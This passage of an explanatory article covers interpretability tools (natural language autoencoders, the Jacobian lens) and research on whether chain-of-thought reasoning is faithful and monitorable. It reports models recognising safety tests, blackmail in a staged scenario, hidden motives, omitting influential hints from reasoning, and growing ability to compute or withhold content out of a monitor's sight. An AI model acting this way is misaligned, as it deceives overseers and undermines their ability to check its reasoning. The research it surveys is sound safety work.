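4. Adjust the verbalizer so that the descriptions with smaller errors become more probable.
5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its error on these descriptions gets smaller.

Adjusting the reconstructor is ordinary regression. The verbalizer is harder to train because ordinary training requires the error to change smoothly with the output, and replacing one word with another, such as "income" with "salary", makes the error jump. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward is the negative of the error.

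An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such input. Reinforcement learning needs a better starting point, so the researchers first cut passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text stops. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The finished NLA still writes in the style of those summaries, so its descriptions read like insights into a model's thinking partly because it was trained on imagined ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this initial training introduces unknown biases.

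They report progress as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) for text about missed payments and (0, 1) for text about a high income. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for the first and exactly (0, 1) for the second, the squared errors are 0.4 and 0, and their average is 0.2. The FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The description of the high income was perfect, while the one of missed payments was hardly better than guessing the average, so a good overall figure says little about any one description.

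The warm start usually brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes several times as much training. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

### From a rhyme to faulty training data

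One test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's large commercial models, usually ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times at the end of the first line. To check whether this information affected the second line, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the reconstructor on both versions, took the difference between the two vectors and added it to the model's activation.

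The change worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme did not change. It did change in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on a layer that earlier work had linked to planning, so the choice of layer may explain the failure.

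Because the edited description contained "mouse", the edit might have made that word more likely without affecting a plan. In an experiment that avoids this problem, a user asked for an odd number, but the developer's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't involve a number, so it must have affected something earlier in the calculation. The setup is fragile, though, and the behaviour doesn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

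The most convincing case involves early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's text, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations with five different languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's native language from slight cues. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. This is strong evidence because the faulty data exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions are accurate. An oracle would probably not have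 helped, because nobody would have thought to ask it about Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked descriptions against an attribution graph, which traces an answer through a model's features. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the question.

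### Does the model suspect a test?

Developers test a new model in staged situations to see whether it behaves safely. If the model recognises a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model's output never mentioned a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in real conversations.

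These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. The low rate in real conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than this, at least on ordinary text. But a description that called a problem "consistent with swebench task format" also counted, and a model can recognise a problem's format without behaving any differently.

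No one can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should strengthen or weaken that belief. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the rate at which the NLA detected the belief fell or stayed the same in every test, although some differences were within the noise. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the activations raised the rate, and subtracting the vector lowered the rate. The rate therefore moves in the right direction, but 26% is not an estimate of how often the model believes it is in a test. In a staged blackmail scenario, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it openly. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention it.

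On a benchmark with a planted hidden motive, AI auditors with an NLA found the motive 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the motive, so it may have drawn on knowledge in its own parameters as well as on the activation. Either source is useful to an auditor who wants to find the motive, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that NLAs read activations accurately. The choice of layer mattered here too, because explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the resulting behaviours but not the motive.

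### Good reconstruction and true sentences

The main objection to NLAs is that training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. The two networks could, for example, develop a private code in which paragraph order or odd word choices carry the information. To test for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But in early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into gibberish while the FVE rose. Readability therefore depends on the warm start and on a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to that starting point, and more training might still make the descriptions unreadable.

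A more immediate problem is that some descriptions contain plainly false statements about the text, which researchers call confabulation. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The verbalizer makes false claims at a substantial rate, which stays about the same throughout training. The errors are usually related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

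Claims about general themes are correct more often than details such as names and quotations. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true, so researchers use recurrence as a filter. If one description of the applicant's page mentions a missed payment in March and the next nine mention only missed payments, the analyst should ignore the month. Deleting a true claim tends to reduce the reconstruction's accuracy more than deleting a false one, which suggests that the reconstructor relies more on true claims. However, this difference is too noisy to show whether any one claim is true.

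All of this evidence concerns claims that a person can check against the text. Filtering by repetition may work less well for claims that can't be checked this way, such as a claim that the model suspects a trap. Nearby activations are similar, so the verbalizer can make the same mistake about each of them. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer more from an activation than the target model did. The edited descriptions and the faulty training data show that NLAs often pick up something real, but neither these results nor a high FVE shows that a particular sentence about a model's reasoning is true.

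### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper method gives a list of words instead of paragraphs. The Jacobian lens measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a slight change in the residual stream at one position $t$ changes the last layer at the same position and every later one, and averaged the results over 1,000 passages:

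$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The method produces one matrix, or table of numbers, per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by its layer's matrix and then apply the step the model normally uses to turn its last layer's output into word probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to write. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication, and its results are often unreadable in the earlier layers.

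Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. The lens connects a direction in the activations to the word "risk" if the direction makes that word more likely in almost any text. If the direction makes "risk" more likely in half of all texts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero, as the Shapley value of the existing loan was in the earlier example.

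When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few such word directions can describe. About 25 directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

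### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses this small part, the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the same amount of "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

To test whether any representation of a spider would work equally well, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that imply it. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space, with about 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

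| What the researchers swapped | New answer as expected |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The model relies mostly on this small part to answer these questions, but not for every task. After the model read a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in this part changed its answer when asked what language the passage was in, and changed its example of a famous author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest directions at every position, the model found multi-step questions almost impossible, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

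Some swaps work much less well. In 192 attempts to change one country, month, animal or number to another across various questions, 76 gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps between countries were the most reliable, and swaps between numbers did poorly. The lens can represent only concepts that are a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. The lists also don't show how the words are related. From a list with "income", "missed" and "risk", the lender couldn't tell whether the model treated the income as making up for the missed payments.

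### Is it a workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the human brain run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) points out that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times.

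In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel objects that a workspace theory is scientifically trivial if it is reduced to what a system can report. The newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* adds another of Hoel's criticisms, that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this but found the logit lens less reliable than their own lens. Hoel's first point has some force, because their lens selects directions by their effect on what the model writes, so those directions would be expected to affect its reports. That method of selection makes it harder to explain why swapping a spider for an ant produces the number 6, or why the Spanish passage continues in Spanish.

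Anthropic published invited comments from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, call the finding a landmark but stress that the model lacks a body, a lasting memory of events and most of the brain's self-sustaining activity. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some representations are especially accessible. They are less sure that these representations form a single system, because the representations could affect the model through many unrelated mechanisms and share little except that the lens can find them.

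Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In his commentary he reports that the main claims held up, although the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of setup mistakes or because the model is weaker. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step. This leaves open a simpler explanation for Qwen, that the direction for "France" already contains some of "Paris". The explanation fits Claude less well, because swapping the intermediate step in Claude takes effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer.

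The part of the activations outside the J-space may matter more than the table suggests. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes adding concepts to that part of Llama-70B's activations and reading them with an NLA. The added concepts affected the model even when it denied noticing anything.

### How researchers use these tools

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Its researchers mainly use them to come up with explanations for strange behaviour, which they then try to confirm by other methods. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes rather than relying on single claims. NLAs also require a lot of computation. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer conversations.

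The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it could screen large numbers of conversations. In one audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and didn't mention them in its answer. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggests that it interpreted them as an attack. Nanda writes in the commentary that this explanation would not have occurred to him. He expects the lens to produce many false alarms but thought it useful enough to plan a version for Google's Gemini models.

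Using the lens to change a model's behaviour gives less certain results. When Gurnee and colleagues removed directions such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario, the share of responses that openly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda objects that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write those words, and that what it writes in its reasoning affects what it does next.

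Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does. A plan might also depend on a concept that has no single-token name.

Both methods need access to activations, so a lender that uses a commercial chatbot can't apply them. Anyone can download a trained NLA for several open models. If the NLA's descriptions kept mentioning the applicant's nationality, a lender using one of those models would have good reason to remove every hint of nationality from the page and rerun the model to see whether the answer changes.

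## Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

The lender's decision trees can't explain in words why they gave an applicant 0.60, but a chatbot asked to explain its answer will nearly always give a reason. How well that reason explains the answer depends partly on when the model wrote it. An explanation written after the answer "she will repay" can't have influenced that answer. If the model first writes about her income and debts, that text, which researchers call a chain of thought, may have helped to produce the answer.

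Writing down intermediate results can help a model because its fixed number of layers limits how much it can calculate per token, and every later step can use those results. But a model may also determine its answer before it starts writing, in which case the written reasoning does not affect the answer. Many researchers overlook this possibility. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

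### Explanations written after the answer

Anthropic's 2025 research on attribution graphs, which trace an answer through a model's features, found that the steps Claude described for simple addition were not the steps it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 correctly, and the graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

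The description gives a correct way to add, so nobody could have faulted it without looking inside the model. Claude probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and separately learned to add by getting sums right. Ordinary training does not force the explanation to match the calculation.

Researchers usually can't trace a model's calculation, so they test its explanations against its behaviour. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of explanation that allow this. The model can list the words that mattered most, black out the words it needed for its answer, or rewrite the input so that its answer would change. For the last two, the researchers feed the altered text back in and check whether the answer changes.

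Larger models are better at the rewriting task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the share of rewrites that changed the model's own answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models' rewrites also overlapped more with the words that people considered important. This is evidence that large models can predict some of their own behaviour, but the task requires little self-knowledge. If a model rewrites "a wonderful film" as "a dreadful film", almost any classifier of film reviews will change its answer, including one that works quite differently from the model. The loan studies had the same problem, since general knowledge about debt was enough to answer.

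### Cutting the reasoning short

A chain of thought allows a more direct test, because researchers can alter it before the model answers. Turpin and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that a chain of thought can mislead. They used demonstrations in the prompt to bias the model towards one answer, as might happen if (A) were the right choice in every demonstration. The model gave the answer the bias favoured, but its chain of thought gave a different reason and did not mention the bias.

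The prompts in that study were built to cause trouble. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at ordinary multiple-choice questions instead, using a model with 175 billion parameters. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, typically about four sentences long, and altered them in four ways:

- **Stop early.** Cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer.
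- **Add a mistake.** Replace one sentence with a wrong version, let the model continue from there, and ask for the answer.
- **Use filler.** Replace the whole text with dots.
- **Paraphrase.** Reword the beginning and let the model continue.

In one example, the written steps clearly affected the answer. The multiple-choice question was what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model's reasoning correctly gave 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%, even though 7.2% was still on the list and was slightly closer to 6%.

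On other tasks they hardly mattered. The last two columns of the table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the points where the researchers stopped the reasoning or added the mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by stopping early | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
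| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On school science questions, the model's answer was nearly always fixed before it wrote any reasoning. The gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the reasoning affects the answer. On the logic puzzles, reasoning often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one point, so it must have replaced right answers with wrong ones almost as often as it replaced wrong answers with right ones.

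The filler test checked whether having more tokens in which to calculate helps the model, whatever those tokens contain, but adding dots did not improve accuracy. The paraphrase test checked whether the exact wording carried hidden information, and rewording made little difference. For this model, the benefit of a chain of thought therefore seems to have come from its ordinary meaning.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. On sums, too, larger models relied less on the written steps, and reliance was also lower when the sums were easier. These results are compatible with the finding that larger models write better counterfactuals, because the two tests measure different abilities. A large model may be good at predicting what would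 change its answer and still not need to write anything down before answering.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignores its written steps might still have taken the same steps internally, in which case the text would be accurate although it had no effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that removing the end of the reasoning disrupted the answers less than inserting a wrong final value, which the models often copied. A model may therefore be able to finish a calculation without the last step, yet copy its value when it is present. Cutting the reasoning short would then make the text seem much less important than adding a mistake would.

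### Do reasoning models mention a hint?

The 2023 models wrote a few sentences of reasoning when the prompt told them to think step by step. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which by default write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. This training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so one might expect these models to rely more on the reasoning they write and to reveal more in it.

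In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). If a model switches to (A) when the hint is there, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that. The models often didn't mention it. In the lender's case, the page about the applicant might end with a note from the branch manager saying that he expects her to repay. The chatbot might change its answer because of the note but write only about her steady job.

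Two studies from 2026 compare the chain of thought with the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* covers 12 open reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A person who reads both the reasoning and the answer would learn about the hint in 88% of these cases, compared with 33% for someone who reads only the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar gap, 87.5% against 28.6%, using a cruder keyword search. Models in that study were also less open about hints that work by social pressure, as the branch manager's note does, than about hints that involve breaking a rule.

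*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether a model will later report a reason that appears in its chain of thought. The researchers inserted a reason into the chain of thought, for example that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. They checked whether the answer omitted Einstein and whether the model would disclose why. As the title indicates, the inserted text shaped the answers, and the models didn't disclose it. So an explanation written afterwards can leave out reasoning that influenced the answer.

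In hint experiments, a hint such as a professor's opinion is so easy to use that a model doesn't need to write about it. Omitting the hint is a failure of disclosure, but we may learn little from it about how much a chain of thought reveals on harder problems.

### When the task is too hard to do without writing

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, pursued this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. People who multiply large numbers on paper don't write down every thought, but anyone who reads their working can see what they were calculating.

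METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, so a correct one almost certainly came from the clue. Anthropic's version used multiple choice, where a model can reach the hinted answer by guessing. Some of METR's 131 clues had to be worked out. In one, an email describes a donkey that eats three inches of a piece of pasta and leaves eight, and the reply says to add four to the solution. The pasta was 11 inches long, so the clue points to 15.

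For each clue, METR measured the probability that the model would solve it without any written reasoning. All the clues it reused from Anthropic's experiment were trivial by this measure. By contrast, in 21,272 runs with clues that the models could solve only by writing out their reasoning, METR found just three where a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

This result depends on a looser definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. The model made up the dream, so its reasoning is unfaithful under the strict definition. METR counts it as faithful under the looser one because it includes every step from the clue to the answer. Under the strict definition, models were unreliable even on complex clues. The looser definition may be enough for a safety team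 that wants to know what a model is doing, but not for an applicant who is entitled to the real reason for a refusal.

METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning and the answer, without the prompt, and judge whether the solver had used a clue. It recognised 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did nearly as well on trivial clues, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the reasoning contains no real solution. The false alarms matter if the behaviour is rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 used a clue, the judge would find about 99 of them but wrongly flag about 3,800 others. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues at all, and acknowledges that this may have led them to mention the clues more often.

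Google DeepMind researchers took a similar approach in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They took hard tasks that a model had solved and scored its reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). They don't present either as a measure of faithfulness, and Claude's schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would score well on both. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are generally more informative to a monitor, which fits the idea that models' written reasoning reveals more when they have more to work out in writing.

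### Models now do more without writing

METR's reassuring result applies to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and the number of such tasks is shrinking. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

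AISI measured the change with maths problems that models had to answer without writing any steps. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and models may do less well on tasks other than maths.

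*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a wider range of tasks and estimated that, without written reasoning, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because the model got nearly everything right on ten of the test sets. To keep the estimate from rising to several hours, the researchers assumed that the model would fail completely on ten imaginary sets of longer problems. Even the low end is above the 7 minutes that they had earlier forecast models might pass by 2028. They also repeated a version of the filler test, using a string of numbers instead of dots, and found that 500 meaningless tokens raised accuracy on competition maths by about 12 points. The 2023 model had gained nothing from filler, but this gain shows that at least one current model can use extra tokens for calculation that the text doesn't show.

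This ability seems to come largely from better pretraining. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without writing. That makes sense, since pretraining rewards a network for predicting each token straight away, with no room for notes. When a textbook goes directly from a problem to its solution, the network can predict the solution well only by doing the missing steps internally.

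They found that some changes to the architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that passes the vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If so, the model can do more calculation between written words. draganover wants all leading companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what the models can do without written reasoning. Neither result means that a model hides anything. A lender that wants reasons still has a problem, because a model that can judge an application in one pass does not need the paragraph it writes first.

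In March 2026, OpenAI's post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that reasoning models had little control over what their reasoning contains. If a model can't choose what appears in its reasoning, the text is more trustworthy as evidence. The second trend AISI found, by December, was that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that this finding covers only explicit instructions, and that AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in normal use.

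Training is a likely explanation. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned of related effects. For example, if developers reward answers that look good to people, the reasoning may also drift towards what looks good, because the same parameters produce both.

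Tomek Korbak, who worked on chain-of-thought monitoring at OpenAI, wrote after the release of GPT-6 Astra that the method "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reports. There are attempts to reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning $C$ carries information about its own output $Y$, given the prompt $X$. The standard measure of this is the mutual information,

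$$I(C;Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Y \mid X, C)}{p(Y \mid X)}\right].$$

If "she will repay" has a probability of 0.5 from the page alone and 0.9 after the reasoning, the reasoning contributes $\log_2 1.8$, or about 0.85 bits. If the answer was already settled before the reasoning, both probabilities would be the same and the reasoning would contribute nothing. The method needs no labels and no monitor to train against. This matters because a model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn only to write what the monitor accepts. The method helped in all three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative by earlier training, and it also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models that had not been altered this way. But reasoning can be informative about an answer without giving its cause. A chain of thought that mentions only the applicant's steady job could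 predict "she will repay" perfectly, even if the branch manager's note determined the answer.

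## What must an explanation cover when the task comes from the prompt?

A branch manager's note can change a chatbot's answer because a language model processes its whole prompt as one text, without firmly separating the facts of a case from the words around them. The lender's decision trees have no column for such a note. Because the model handles its prompt this way, a user can also give the chatbot a new task by typing it in.

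In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term in-context learning for a model taking its task from the prompt while its parameters stay the same. In the zero-shot case, the model gets only an instruction. In the few-shot case, it typically got 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. To explain an answer, one needs to know whether the model learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one from its training, which Brown and colleagues left open.

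### A new function for every prompt

After training, a conventional model is a fixed function $f(x)$. Attribution methods assume such a function. An LLM with parameters $\theta$ computes

$$f_\theta(x; C),$$

where $x$ is the item in question and $C$ is the rest of the context, such as instructions, demonstrations, documents and earlier messages. If an analyst keeps $C$ fixed, this is again a function of $x$ alone, and SHAP can explain it. But a different $C$ gives a different function, and scores for the parts of $x$ can't explain why the model is computing this one.

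An explanation therefore has to cover which parts of $C$ set the task, which parts served as evidence for this answer, and what came from the parameters. The prompt doesn't label its parts by role, so a sentence like "Our branch rarely lends to restaurants" could be a fact to weigh or a rule to apply.

Take a prompt with four labelled film reviews and a fifth that needs a label.

| Review | Label |
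|---|---|
| A wonderful cast. | positive |
| I left halfway through. | negative |
| Funny from start to finish. | positive |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative |
| Slow at first, but superb. | ? |

If the model answers "positive", token scores for the fifth review would probably show "superb" counting for that answer and "slow" counting against it. If an analyst then swaps the labels, so that the favourable reviews are "negative" and the others "positive", a model that follows the new labels answers "negative". "Superb" now counts for "negative", although the fifth review hasn't changed. The review's token scores show how the model applies a rule to it, but not where the rule came from. The model may have inferred the rule from the four labels, or it may have recognised a sentiment task and used what it had learned in training about the word "positive". An analyst can test this by removing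 a demonstration, changing the labels or changing the order of the demonstrations.

### Dropping a demonstration

If the analyst deletes the first review, the answer will probably stay the same, because the other three still make the task clear. That doesn't show that the first review was irrelevant. If she deletes both negative reviews, "positive" is the only label left, and the effect can be drastic.

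Liu (*In-Context Fixation*, 2026) gave six base models, with up to 8 billion parameters, eight demonstrations that all had the same label. After eight demonstrations labelled "cat", the models classified descriptions of dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% after balanced demonstrations. They did about as badly on sentiment. These figures cover only the items whose correct label was missing from the demonstrations. The models were trivially right on the others, so overall accuracy would be around one half.

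The change can be abrupt. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and never when all eight were. The one "dog" label would therefore get a far higher score than any "cat" label, mostly because it was the only "dog" label. A chat model used in its normal format may be less prone to this. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the gap between balanced and uniform labels was 18 points, though Liu found that the benefit of the chat format varied between model families.

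A demonstration is also more informative if it rules out other tasks. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, with the USA as the query. Both pairs fit "capital" and "largest city", so an analyst who drops either one learns nothing about which rule the model is using. Pairing Australia with Sydney would rule out "capital". In a test of naming the sport associated with a country, Qwen3-235B got 20% right after eight ambiguous demonstrations and 60% after eight that pointed to one rule.

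### Random labels and flipped labels

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes random labels, which test whether the model still gives the true answer, from flipped labels, which test whether it adopts the opposite rule.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave demonstrations random labels on 26 datasets, using 16 demonstrations and models of up to 175 billion parameters. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. It fell more when they replaced the demonstration texts with unrelated sentences (3 to 16 points in most set-ups) or the labels with random English words (5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly). The demonstrations seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels to use and how to lay out the answer. Such a model would probably call the fifth review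 "positive" however the analyst shuffled the four labels.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels and got a different result. With 16 demonstrations per class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped rule most of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. The two studies are compatible because random labels give no consistent evidence for any rule (with two labels, about half are correct), whereas flipped labels all support the same one.

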